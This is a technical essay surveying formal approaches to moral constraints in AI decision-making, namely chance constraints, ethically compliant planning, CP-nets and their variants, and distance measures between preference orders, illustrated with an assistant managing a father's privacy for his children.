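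Philosophers disagree about whether these problems are fatal. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that orthodox expected utility theory gives moral absolutists a way to answer their critics, and *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. The assistant has a more direct remedy.

### A limit on the risk

A *chance constraint* permits an act only if the probability of a violation is low enough:

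$$P(\text{violation} \mid a) \le \delta$$

Greene and colleagues proposed such bounds to prevent reckless behaviour. They also proposed programs that would search for decisions within the bounds, using a model of how uncertain the environment is. If $\delta$ is 5%, the assistant may consider location sharing, which has a one-in-a-million risk, and the siblings' preferences then determine whether it is used. If the risk were above 5%, the siblings couldn't override the constraint, however many of them there were. A chance constraint thus solves the problems of group size and negligible risks, provided the assistant's probabilities are accurate.

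Someone still has to choose $\delta$. Philosophers call the corresponding moral position a *threshold view*, and critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. In Tarsney's example, it would be odd if a 27% chance of breaking a promise were fine and a 28% chance forbidden.

Tarsney argues that one threshold is not arbitrary. Suppose you have a ticket to a game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house and can't remember. He assigns these values, with the infinities standing for an absolute duty to keep promises:

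| | You promised | You didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint | $+\infty$ | 5 |
| Go to the game | $-\infty$ | 20 |

Tarsney uses a principle called *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Say there is a 50% chance that you promised to paint. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, but the game has only a 50% chance of that. Each has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth $+\infty$. So painting dominates, and you should paint. If the chance of a promise is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting only 49%, so neither option dominates. In this simple case, the principle forbids the game exactly when the risk of breaking a promise is at least 50%.

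The argument doesn't use expected values, so the infinities cause no paralysis. But a threshold of 50% is far too permissive for an assistant that is unsure whether the father has consented to a camera. Tarsney makes a similar point about a judge, who surely can't ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He regards the principle as a minimum, which leaves room for stricter ones. A designer who chooses 5% satisfies it in this kind of case, but needs a separate justification for that figure. It seems reasonable to set a lower threshold for more serious violations. Tarsney warns, though, that a rule sensitive to both probability and seriousness moves towards weighing expected values, which absolutists wanted to avoid.

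A related proposal is to ignore any outcome that is sufficiently improbable. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses this proposal and its sensitivity to how the possibilities are divided. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a hacker sees the father's camera footage and a separate 3% chance that the installer does. If the assistant ignores outcomes with a probability below 5%, it will ignore both, although the chance that at least one of them sees the footage is nearly 6%. A chance constraint should therefore bound the total probability of breaking a rule, not the probability of each way of breaking it.

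### Two skiers

Adding up the ways one act could go wrong does not help when there are several acts. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for threshold views with an example that Tarsney sets out in detail. Two skiers are coming down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone who is endangering them innocently. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately. Each skier's probability of innocence is just below your threshold, so you ought to shoot each one. But the probability that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both.

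The siblings' assistant would face this problem all the time. Suppose Ana and Ben each request something that has a 4% chance of revealing their father's medical records, and that the two risks are independent. Each request passes a 5% bound. If the assistant grants both, the probability of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84%. After 17 such requests a leak is more likely than not, even though the assistant has never broken its rule.

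Tarsney replies that an absolutist should judge each choice separately. On his view, which he calls *Minimalism*, a combination of acts has no riskiness of its own to compare with the threshold. If each shot is permissible, then so are both. This gives consistent verdicts, and it fits the idea that you should not break a constraint once to avoid breaking it five times later. But suppose you can shoot both skiers with one bullet. If you could also shoot each one separately, Tarsney says that you still face two choices, one about each skier, and may shoot both. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice, and its risk is too high. Tarsney admits that it is extremely counterintuitive for the permissibility of the shot to depend on whether you could have shot the skiers separately.

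Suppose it is permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people. Then a thousand agents may each do so for different groups of ten, and an innocent person will almost certainly die. It seems that a single agent may also take all thousand risks over a lifetime, or take them at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or press one master button that does the same thing. If so, it is hard to see why she may not press the master button when it is the only button, or when she knows that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, or when she knows their names. She would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop this series of steps is between the case where she has a thousand separate choices and the case where she has only the master button.

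This may be the best an absolutist can do, but Minimalism would be a bad rule for the assistant. The assistant will make many small decisions about the same person, as its designers can predict. If they judge each decision separately, they accept a near-certain leak over the whole series.

### Bounding a whole plan

The designers can instead apply the bound to everything the assistant does over some period. With a 5% limit for the month, it may grant Ana's request or Ben's but not both. But the combined risk depends on how the two risks are related. If both requests use the same server and could cause a leak only through the same fault, the combined risk is 4% and the assistant may grant both.

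Tarsney objects that this approach gives each agent a "moral risk budget". He finds it implausible that one agent may do something another may not, simply because the other has used up more of her budget. It will also annoy Ben, whose request may fail only because Ana made hers first. However, the limit makes sense if it applies to the father's total risk rather than to each agent. Ben's request is worse than it would have been last week because the father is already exposed to a 4% risk. This answer does not cover Tarsney's thousand acts, which endanger different people, but much of what the siblings' assistant does affects one person, their father.

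In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, developed a planning framework that evaluates whole plans in this way. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a model of an environment that moves from state to state with certain probabilities depending on what the agent does. A *policy* $\pi$ specifies what to do in every state. The program solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

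where $V^{\pi}$ is how well the policy is expected to perform the task and $\rho$ is a moral test that it either passes or fails. The designer can choose between several tests. One requires that no action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. This has the same weakness as an infinite cost, because if every action carries some risk, no policy passes. Another, modelled on virtue ethics, allows only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state.

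The most relevant test for the siblings gives each neglected duty a penalty and limits the expected total over the whole plan. If a leak has a penalty of 1 and the limit is 0.05, granting both 4% requests gives an expected total of 0.08, which exceeds the limit. The expected number of leaks is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so this test also keeps that probability to 5% or less. The guarantee is weaker if penalties differ, because a 1% risk of a violation with a penalty of 100 uses up as much of the limit as a certain violation with a penalty of 1. It is also weaker in the program that Svegliato and colleagues use to find the best policy, which discounts the future, so a leak next year counts for less than one today. Still, the penalties trade off only against each other, and the limit stays the same however much the principals would gain from a violation and however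 many of them there are.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated self-driving car that had to cross a city. They measured the *price of morality*, the performance the car loses by passing the test. Forbidding it to drive above the speed limit reduced performance by 15% to 20%, depending on the route. Also forbidding it to drive at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to between 21% and 28%. When the test set a limit on penalties instead, the loss shrank as the limit was loosened, reaching 7% to 19% at the loosest limit. The strictest virtue test, which also kept the car away from highways and busy places, reduced performance by 94% on one route.

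They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow a set of rules, once by changing the rewards for the task and once by defining duties and penalties. One of the rules allowed a certain kind of fast driving at most once on average. All the experts met the requirements when they used duties and penalties. When they changed the rewards, most produced a car that broke the rules or was slower than it needed to be, and the work took 45 minutes on average instead of 24. The evidence is weak because only seven people took part and they used the researchers' own software, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which a small change in a weight can determine whether a constraint holds.

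The framework has one reward function for the task, so someone would have to combine the siblings' preferences before using it. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) extends the framework to settings where the agent has to consider a moral community.

A bound on risk can also leave the assistant with no solution. Kolker and colleagues use the example of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and needs to survive for two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, and so a 16% chance of surviving both. If he takes insulin from the house of his neighbour Carla, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will die. With a 5% limit on the risk of anyone dying, Hal may do neither. Svegliato and colleagues call such a problem *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider the system or, if it is safe to do so,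 adjust the moral requirements. This is sensible before the system goes into use, but it doesn't settle what an assistant already in use should do in a case like Hal's.

Kolker and colleagues' planner evaluates each possible outcome of each action in hindsight. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a moral theory and another action could have avoided the violation and was less likely to lead to one. The planner then picks the action with the lowest probability of ending in such an outcome. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories by importance. Because the planner returns an action even when every option is seriously wrong, a designer who wants the siblings to know about a dilemma should have the assistant check for one first.

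### Formal Raising

A more recent proposal returns to lexical priority and leaves out probabilities altogether. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, represent an ethical model as a list of properties:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{(P_i, \pi_i, h_i) \mid i = 1, \dots, n\}$$

Each action either satisfies or violates a property $P_i$, such as truthfulness. The property's priority is $\pi_i$, and the flag $h_i$ marks whether it is a strict rule. In the paper's illustration, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40, and non-discrimination is a strict rule. When the program compares two actions, one that breaks a strict rule ranks below one that breaks none. Otherwise the program works down from the highest priority until it finds a level at which one action violates fewer properties than the other, and prefers that action. If it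 finds no such level, it reports that the model doesn't rank the two actions, and a person can choose between them or the choice can be based on a non-ethical goal.

Ranking constraints by priority makes exceptions unnecessary. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers a lie to the truth because life has a higher priority than truthfulness, but it still records the lie as a violation. The number of principals makes no difference, since their preferences could only break ties.

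But the strict flag can make a rule outrank life in one situation and rank below it in another, which designers might not expect. In Drechsler and Plump's example, the program rightly rejects a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience. It would also reject a discriminatory action that saved a life, as long as a non-discriminatory alternative existed, because protection of life is only a priority and not a strict rule. If every action breaks a strict rule, the program is supposed to report this. The comparison procedure they print then treats non-discrimination as an ordinary property with priority 80, below life and serious harm.

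Because each property is either violated or not, the program also ignores how many people a violation affects and how severe it is. It would endanger a hundred people rather than endanger one person and tell a lie, because both options violate the protection of life and only the second violates truthfulness. Risk is also treated as all or nothing. Drechsler and Plump describe the protection of life as avoiding "substantial danger", so somebody has to decide how much danger is substantial before the program runs. That threshold is in effect a chance constraint, but it does not appear in the list of priorities, where people could inspect it.

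Drechsler and Plump implemented the comparison procedure as a small C program and illustrated it with five invented scenarios, including the attacker, an emergency that requires disclosing private information, and an adviser who uses emotional pressure. They specified which actions violate which properties in each scenario. The examples show how the procedure works but do not test whether it would choose well in practice. The "raising" in the title refers to a larger plan to use such properties throughout a language model's training, for instance by turning the program's results into training examples. Drechsler and Plump also sketch rules about sequences of actions, such as requiring consent before a sensitive step. They report no experiment with a language model, and they acknowledge that a correct comparison can still lead to the wrong choice if the system incorrectly predicts the effects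 of its actions.

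## CP-nets and the "all else equal" reading

Costs, penalties and limits on risk require numbers, which people often find hard to supply. CP-nets, the conditional preference networks of the 2016 agenda, require only statements such as "if we're having meat, I prefer red wine to white". *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard version for ordinary preferences like this one.

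Suppose the siblings' father is changing doctors and the assistant has to send his medical records to the new one. The assistant either gets his consent first ($x$) or doesn't ($\bar{x}$), and sends the records either quickly ($y$) or slowly ($\bar{y}$). Most people would say that consent takes priority over speed, but this is hard to express in a CP-net.

### Features, parents and tables

A CP-net is a graph whose nodes are the features of a decision. An arrow from one feature to another makes the first a *parent* of the second, which means the best value of the second may depend on the value of the first. Each feature $F$ has a *conditional preference table*, with one row for every combination $u$ of values that its parents can take. Each row ranks the possible values of $F$ from best to worst.

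The rows compare outcomes only *ceteris paribus*, or "all else equal". If row $u$ ranks $f$ above $f'$, then

$$u f w \succ u f' w \quad \text{for every } w$$

where $w$ gives a value to each of the remaining features. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who once told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He didn't mean that any round table would be better than any square one, only that it would be better than a square one of similar height, wood, price and so on.

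A *worsening flip* changes one feature to a value that its table ranks lower. One outcome *dominates* another if a series of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a net without cycles, one outcome dominates another exactly when every ranking that fits all the tables puts the first above the second. If these rankings order two outcomes differently, the net leaves the pair unranked.

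A CP-net can be far smaller than the ranking it describes. Twenty features with two values each have 1,048,576 possible outcomes. If no feature has more than three parents, each table has at most $2^3 = 8$ rows, so the whole net has at most 160. The net stays small only if features have few parents, because each extra parent with two values doubles the table. A feature that depended on all the other 19 would need 524,288 rows.

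CP-nets appeal to Loreggia and colleagues because they need no numbers and allow conditional statements. Studies of moral dilemmas show that people's judgements depend on the context, though sometimes for no clear reason. Designers may not want to copy judgements that lack a clear reason, but they will need conditions even for a strict rule, such as one that requires consent only when the patient can give it. The tables are also easy to read, since each row can be read as a short sentence that the siblings could check.

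### Why consent does not come first

One example is a net with no arrows whose tables rank consent above no consent and quick above slow. The best outcome is then "consent and quick", and the worst is "no consent and slow". "Consent and slow" and "no consent and quick" fall in between. Getting from one of these to the other means making one feature worse and the other better. A series of worsening flips can't do that, so the net leaves the pair unranked.

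Suppose Ana would never give up consent for speed, while Ben would do so to save a day. If both think consent and speed are good, all else equal, they will fill in the same tables, so the assistant can't tell from the net which of them it is dealing with.

This matters when the best outcome is unavailable. Suppose the father is away for a week, so the assistant cannot both ask him and send the records quickly, and the slow route is by post and requires his signature, so the assistant cannot use it without his consent. Only the two unranked outcomes remain, and the net gives no basis for choosing between them.

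### Precedence as a by-product

Now suppose the preference about speed depends on consent. Quick is better with consent, but slow is better without it, perhaps because a delay gives the father time to find out and object.

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | none | consent ≻ no consent |
| Speed | with consent | quick ≻ slow |
| Speed | without consent | slow ≻ quick |

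Each step in the following series is a worsening flip:

$$xy \succ x\bar{y} \succ \bar{x}\bar{y} \succ \bar{x}y$$

The best outcome is "consent and quick", followed by "consent and slow", "no consent and slow" and finally "no consent and quick". The order is total, and both outcomes with consent rank above both without it. Boutilier and colleagues find the same pattern in a net about soup and wine, and call it somewhat surprising that preferences about a parent variable take priority over preferences about its child.

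Consent takes precedence over speed because of the arrow from consent to speed, whatever the reason for the arrow, even though nobody has said that consent matters more. If slow were better with consent and quick were better without it, consent would still come first, and the order would be "consent and slow", "consent and quick", "no consent and quick", "no consent and slow".

An arrow in the other direction gives speed precedence. A designer might think that the assistant should ask the father before a quick transfer, but that asking before a slow one would only worry him, since he will have time to object anyway. If quick is better than slow, "no consent and quick" then ranks above "consent and slow", even though the designer only meant to specify when the assistant should ask.

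The most common view of consent is probably that speed is good whether or not people have consented, but is not a reason to act without their consent. A CP-net can't express this view. To give consent priority over speed, the designer would have to enter a preference for slowness that nobody has. The tables are therefore less transparent than they look, because a reader can agree with every row without noticing which features take precedence.

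Even this accidental precedence is not lexical priority. Suppose that the assistant also tells the father when the records have gone, either by phone or by letter. A phone call is better after a quick transfer and a letter is better after a slow one. Boutilier and colleagues give a net with the same structure, in which the eight outcomes are fully ranked except for one pair. Here, that pair is:

- with consent, slowly, followed by a phone call;
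- without consent, slowly, followed by a letter.

The first outcome violates two minor preferences, because a quick transfer would have been better and a letter would have suited a slow one. The second violates only the preference for consent. The net does not rank either outcome above the other, so an unnecessary phone call is enough to stop consent from taking precedence.

### One best outcome, or several

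If a net has no cycles and its tables are complete and contain no ties, it has a single best outcome. To find it, the program goes through the features, parents before children, and gives each one the best value in the row that applies. In the last example, it chooses consent, then a quick transfer, then a phone call. If the father cannot be reached, the program can first fix "no consent", and the same procedure then gives a slow transfer and a letter. Boutilier and colleagues call this a *forward sweep*. It takes time proportional to the number of features. The result dominates every other outcome that agrees with the fixed values, because changing any such outcome's features to the chosen values one at a time, in the same order, never makes it worse.

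When a moral order has priority over the siblings' preferences, a single best outcome is a drawback, because the siblings have nothing to decide whenever that outcome is available. A moral net therefore needs ties or gaps in its ordering.

Ties can make a CP-net's tables inconsistent. Suppose it makes no moral difference whether the siblings share their father's location, but he should get a notice if they do and shouldn't get one if they don't, since it would be false. Then sharing with a notice is better than sharing without one. Sharing without a notice is exactly as good as neither sharing nor sending a notice, which is better than sending a notice without sharing. But sending a notice without sharing is exactly as good as sharing with a notice, so sharing with a notice is better than itself, and no ranking fits the tables. Boutilier and colleagues describe this problem in general terms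 and warn against declaring two values equally good if another preference depends on which of them holds.

The designer can avoid the contradiction by leaving the table for location sharing blank. The net then has two unbeaten outcomes, sharing the location and giving notice or doing neither, and the siblings can choose between them. The forward sweep still works if it branches at each such gap. Each further unbeaten outcome takes only linear time to find, although there may be exponentially many of them.

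Sometimes two preferences depend on each other. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. The CP-net for these preferences is cyclic but consistent, and no acyclic net gives the same order. They also cite a result that, for features with two values, the strict rankings that fit some acyclic net are an exponentially small share of all strict rankings. This supports Loreggia and colleagues' worry that a designer using CP-nets may only be able to approximate the true ethical ordering.

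Cycles can also produce contradictions. Suppose Ben thinks location sharing is useful only if his father doesn't know about it, because his father would leave his phone at home if he knew. If Ben's table for sharing is combined with the rule that the father should get a notice exactly when the siblings share his location, the assistant can always find an improvement, and four improvements bring it back to where it started. A net without cycles cannot contain such a contradiction if its tables are complete and have no ties.

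### Adding statements of importance

The obvious way to put consent first is to say so. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, extend CP-nets with statements that one feature matters more than another. They call the result a *TCP-net*, where the T stands for tradeoffs. If neither of two features $X$ and $Y$ affects which values of the other are better, "$X$ is more important than $Y$" means that

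$$x_i\, y_a\, w \succ x_j\, y_b\, w$$

whenever $x_i$ is better than $x_j$, for any values $y_a$ and $y_b$ and any fixed values $w$ of the remaining features. With the two original statements about consent and speed, this ranks "consent and slow" above "no consent and quick" without any invented preference for slowness.

Importance can also be conditional. Consent might matter more than speed on an ordinary day, but less if the father is unconscious in an ambulance. A TCP-net records such statements in an additional table attached to the pair of features. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) points out that people don't have to draw the graph themselves, because a program can arrange their statements of preference and importance into a net.

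Brafman and colleagues allow importance statements to compare only two features, because they think that people would not naturally compare more and that allowing it would make the nets much harder to compute with. This is a serious restriction for moral constraints, since people often say things like "No amount of convenience justifies going without consent", which compares one feature with many. Suppose the assistant must also consider cost, and the designer states that consent is more important than speed and more important than low cost. Someone who valued consent at 3, speed at 2 and low cost at 2 would agree with both statements, but would still give up consent for a transfer that was both quick and cheap, since 2 + 2 is more than 3. This person's ranking is consistent with both statements, so the TCP-net leaves "consent, slow and expensive" unranked against "no consent, quick and cheap".

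More general languages can express this. *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* (Wilson, 2011) uses a language that covers both lexicographic and conditional preferences, and gives conditions that guarantee a set of statements is consistent. TCP-nets also need consistency checks, because a designer could rank consent above speed, speed above cost and cost above consent, which no ranking can satisfy. Brafman and colleagues identify a class of TCP-nets that are always consistent, but a designer still has to check that a given net belongs to it.

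### Lexicographic trees

A *lexicographic preference tree* is organized by the importance of features. Li and Kazimipour define it in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* as a tree in which each node is a feature and each feature appears once on every path from root to leaf. The most important feature is at the root. Each node has its own preference table, and the order of the features below it may depend on the value of that node's feature. In one of their examples, a traveller cares most about whether a flight is by day or by night. The next most important feature is the departure date for a day flight and the number of stops for a night flight.

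To compare two outcomes, a program starts at the root and follows the branch that matches their shared values until it reaches a feature on which they differ. It uses the table at that node to determine which outcome is better and ignores the features below it. If consent is at the root, any outcome with consent therefore ranks above any without it, even if the other is quicker, cheaper or more convenient. The comparison takes at most one step per feature.

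In return, the designer has to rank every feature by importance, including features nobody has a view about. A tree leaves no pair of outcomes unranked, so if it were used as the moral order and given priority, it would leave the siblings no choice. The designer can avoid this by putting only the morally relevant features in the tree. Outcomes that agree on these features are then tied, and the siblings' preferences can decide between them. Trees can also become very large. Twenty binary features in a fixed order need only 20 nodes, but if the tree branches at every node above the last level, it needs 1,048,575.

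### Adding hard constraints

A CP-net is a poor replacement for the filter that protects the father from all three kinds of monitoring at once. The filter is a hard constraint, so it excludes "all three on" whatever the alternatives are. A designer could try to express the same rule in a single row of a CP-net: if location sharing and the camera are both on, it is better not to read his messages. With every other row blank, the net ranks only one pair of outcomes, with "location and camera" above "all three on". If a fault means that the assistant can't stop reading messages, "location and camera" is unavailable, and none of the remaining outcomes beats "all three on". Similar rows for the other two features would help in this case, but they would make the net cyclic and still leave "all three on" unranked against location sharing alone.

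It therefore makes sense to use both, so that the constraint removes forbidden outcomes and the CP-net ranks the rest. This is easy if the constraint only fixes the value of a feature. For example, if consent is compulsory, the program fixes that value and completes the forward sweep as usual. A constraint that forbids a combination of values is harder, because the sweep may lead to the forbidden combination. The program must then search the permitted outcomes for one that no other permitted outcome dominates.

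Goldsmith and colleagues explain that dominance can have two meanings here. In the week when the father is away, only "consent and slow" and "no consent and quick" are possible. In the net where the preference about speed depends on consent, the series of flips connecting these outcomes passes through "no consent and slow", which is impossible. The usual definition allows this, so "consent and slow" dominates and the assistant should wait for consent. A stricter definition requires every step to satisfy the constraints. Under that definition, neither outcome dominates the other, and the assistant may send the records without asking.

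The stricter definition takes much less computation to apply, because the program only has to check whether a single flip would improve a permitted outcome without breaking a constraint. But under that definition, consent no longer takes precedence in the situation where the father needs it to. The usual definition is better for moral purposes, though it may require the program to compare many pairs of outcomes.

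### Comparing two bad options

Comparing two outcomes is much harder than finding the best outcome. A series of flips may have to change a feature and later change it back, because flipping other features requires it to have different values at different times. Boutilier and colleagues construct a chain of five features in which two outcomes differ in only three features, but the shortest series of flips between them has nine steps. They point out that searching for such a series is a kind of planning problem, with outcomes as states and flips as actions. Goldsmith and colleagues use the same connection to prove that comparison in general nets is as hard as planning.

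The difficulty depends on the shape of the net. The first three results below assume two-valued features and a limit on the number of parents.

| Shape of the net | Difficulty of a dominance query |
| --- | --- |
| Tree: at most one parent per feature | Time grows with the square of the number of features |
| No loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
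| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves every *NP-complete* problem without taking exponential time in the worst case, and computer scientists believe *PSPACE-complete* problems are harder still. Checking whether a cyclic net is consistent is also PSPACE-complete, and the results of Goldsmith and colleagues extend to TCP-nets. These results concern the worst case, and Boutilier and colleagues expect many comparisons to be manageable with ways of shortening the search, such as never changing features at the bottom of the net that already have the right values.

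Loreggia and colleagues worry about an agent that has little time to choose between two options, both with catastrophic effects. The forward sweep would not help this agent. It can find the best outcome overall, or the best one with certain features fixed, but fixing features cannot limit the search to two options that differ in several features. The sweep might combine the best parts of each into an outcome the agent cannot bring about. To learn whether one option is better, the agent has to ask whether it dominates the other. Laing (2020) calls such questions natural and essential for reasoning about preferences.

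However, the agent may only need to avoid choosing the worse of two options, which takes less computation. Boutilier and colleagues also study *ordering queries*, which test only whether a ranking that fits the tables could put one option above the other. If two options agree on all the ancestors of some feature (its parents, their parents and so on), and the first has the better value for that feature, then the second cannot dominate the first. In a complete net without cycles or ties, a program can always use this test to find an option that the other doesn't dominate, in time proportional to the number of features. For the pair of outcomes with the phone call and the letter, it would find that the one with consent is safe to choose.

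The siblings' assistant must choose the higher-ranked option if the moral order ranks the two, and should follow the siblings' preferences if the order leaves them unranked. An ordering query can't always distinguish these cases. The tables of a moral order should also usually have gaps, and Boutilier and colleagues say that their guarantee of a quick answer to an ordering query doesn't hold for such tables. They conjecture that the problem becomes hard.

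If the assistant may have to act in an emergency, its designers could restrict the moral net to a tree, in which each feature has at most one parent. Comparisons would then be fast even with gaps in the tables, and 20 binary features would need at most 39 rows. But the best value of each feature could depend directly on only one other feature. For example, whether to ask for consent could depend on whether the father is in danger or on whether he can answer, but not on both, unless the designers merged the two into one feature with four values.

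## Measuring how far preferences stray from a moral order

If one CP-net represents a moral order and another represents someone's preferences, a program can measure how much the two disagree. Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable based a decision procedure on this idea in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018). Rossi had earlier suggested merging the two nets and giving the moral order priority. The newer procedure instead lets people act on preferences that conflict with the moral order, as long as the overall disagreement is small.

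### Two thresholds

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The program measures the distance between the preference net and the moral net.
2. If the distance is within a first threshold, the preferences are "close enough" and the agent follows them.
3. Otherwise, the program moves down the preference order from the best outcome until it reaches a satisfactory compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between individual decisions, determines what counts as one.

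In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and doesn't mind running over certain small animals. If the driver's preferences are too far from society's moral order, the system searches for a less preferred but more acceptable way of driving. They want the resulting decision to remain nearly as good by the driver's own standards.

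Rossi and Mattei don't explain how to choose the thresholds. They say they use CP-nets for both orders because priorities are easier to compare and combine in the same format. They acknowledge that CP-nets can't express everything, and ask whether the approach could work with more expressive logics.

### Counting reversed pairs

The distance itself comes from Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*. They adapt the *Kendall tau distance*, a standard measure that counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, so the adapted version has three cases. For each pair of outcomes, the program adds

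- 0 if both nets rank the pair the same way or neither ranks it;
- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways;
- a penalty $p$ if only one of them ranks it.

The penalty must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. With a penalty below 0.5, going from one net to another through a third could be shorter than going directly, so the measure would no longer be a true distance. The program then divides the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

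Take the two features from the father's medical records, consent ($x$) and a quick transfer ($y$), and suppose that neither depends on the other. The moral order prefers $x$ to $\bar{x}$ and $y$ to $\bar{y}$. Someone else's preferences are the same except that they reverse $x$. With $p = 0.5$, the six pairs of outcomes contribute as follows:

| Pair | Better in the moral order | Better in the preferences | Adds |
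| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $xy$ and $x\bar{y}$ | $xy$ | $xy$ | 0 |
| $\bar{x}y$ and $\bar{x}\bar{y}$ | $\bar{x}y$ | $\bar{x}y$ | 0 |
| $xy$ and $\bar{x}y$ | $xy$ | $\bar{x}y$ | 1 |
| $x\bar{y}$ and $\bar{x}\bar{y}$ | $x\bar{y}$ | $\bar{x}\bar{y}$ | 1 |
| $xy$ and $\bar{x}\bar{y}$ | $xy$ | unranked | 0.5 |
| $x\bar{y}$ and $\bar{x}y$ | unranked | $\bar{x}y$ | 0.5 |

The distance is 3/6, or 0.5. Reversing $y$ instead of $x$ also gives 0.5, because the two features play the same role in the net.

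This calculation soon becomes impractical. Ten two-valued features give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and working out how a net ranks even one pair can be hard. Loreggia and colleagues state that no program can decide in polynomial time whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They derive this from an earlier proof that deciding whether two CP-nets give the same ranking is NP-complete.

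However, the result doesn't seem to apply to the nets they use. They assume that these nets have no cycles or redundant arrows, and they say that the distance between two such nets is zero only if the graphs and tables are identical. A program can check that quickly by comparing the tables. The practical difficulty is computing the distance when it isn't zero. They conjecture that this is also intractable, but do not prove it.

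### Two approximations

They therefore define two approximations that a program can calculate directly from the tables. It first copies rows where necessary, so that each feature has the same parents in both nets. It then finds the rows on which the nets disagree and computes

$$\frac{\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{differing rows}} 2^{\,m-1-|Pa(r)|}\; 2^{\,k(r)}}{\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{all rows}} 2^{\,m-1-|Pa(r)|}\; 2^{\,k(r)}}$$

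where $m$ is the number of features and $|Pa(r)|$ is the number of parents of the feature that row $r$ belongs to. The first factor is the number of pairs of outcomes that the row ranks directly. The two approximations differ only in $k(r)$:

- In *O-CPD*, $k(r)$ is the number of features that come later in a fixed order. Both nets must be compatible with this order, which means that parents always come before their children.
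- In *I-CPD*, $k(r)$ is the number of features that depend directly on the row's feature. This version needs no common order.

(The printed formula for I-CPD adds up the denominator over features instead of rows. For some nets this would give distances above 1, so the version here is presumably what they intended.)

O-CPD amounts to replacing each net with a lexicographic ranking, in which the first feature matters most, and counting reversed pairs. In the example with two features, the weights are 4 and 2. If $x$ comes first, reversing $x$ gives a distance of 4/6, or 0.67, and reversing $y$ gives 0.33. If $y$ comes first, the two values swap. Neither feature depends on the other, so both orders are equally legitimate. I-CPD gives 0.5 for reversing either feature, which is correct here.

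The differences grow with the number of features. With ten independent features, the exact distance for reversing any one of them is about 0.25, but O-CPD gives 0.50 for the first feature in the order and 0.001 for the last.

O-CPD is also useful in voting. If the siblings' nets share an order, the siblings can vote on one feature at a time, each using the row that fits the results so far. Loreggia and colleagues prove that the winner is the same as in the nearest set of nets, measured by O-CPD, in which everyone has the same preferences. This helps to justify the voting rule as a compromise between the siblings, but it doesn't involve a moral order.

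### How accurate the approximations are

Loreggia and colleagues had no suitable data on real preferences, so they generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine. They set $p$ to 0.5 and compared the approximations with the exact distance. Computing the exact distance between two nets with nine features took about 33 seconds, while either approximation took 27 milliseconds.

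They also checked how often each approximation was wrong about which of two nets was closer to a third. When the nets shared an order, O-CPD was wrong in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%. Two simple baselines, which turned the tables into vectors and measured the angle or distance between them, did worse.

The paper claims both that the *average* error is never more than 10% and that the approximation is "never more than 10% away from the true distance". The results appear only as charts of averages, so at best they support the first claim. The example with two features refutes the second, since O-CPD gives 0.67 or 0.33 when the exact distance is 0.5, an error of a third in either direction.

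Even the average is less reassuring than it looks. Loreggia and colleagues report the mean of

$$\frac{\text{exact distance} - \text{approximation}}{\text{exact distance}}$$

without taking absolute values, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the example, the errors of −33% and +33% have a mean of zero. They do prove a limit on O-CPD's error, based on the number of pairs a net leaves unranked, but they call their theoretical bounds very loose. Ten independent features leave 89% of all pairs unranked.

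### CPMetric

A later test against a neural network gives better figures for I-CPD. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained the network to predict the exact distance between two CP-nets from their graphs and tables. They again used random nets, now with three to seven features, and tested the network on nets not used in training. The table gives the mean absolute error on the scale from 0 to 1, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The network's figures are for the best of three versions at each size.

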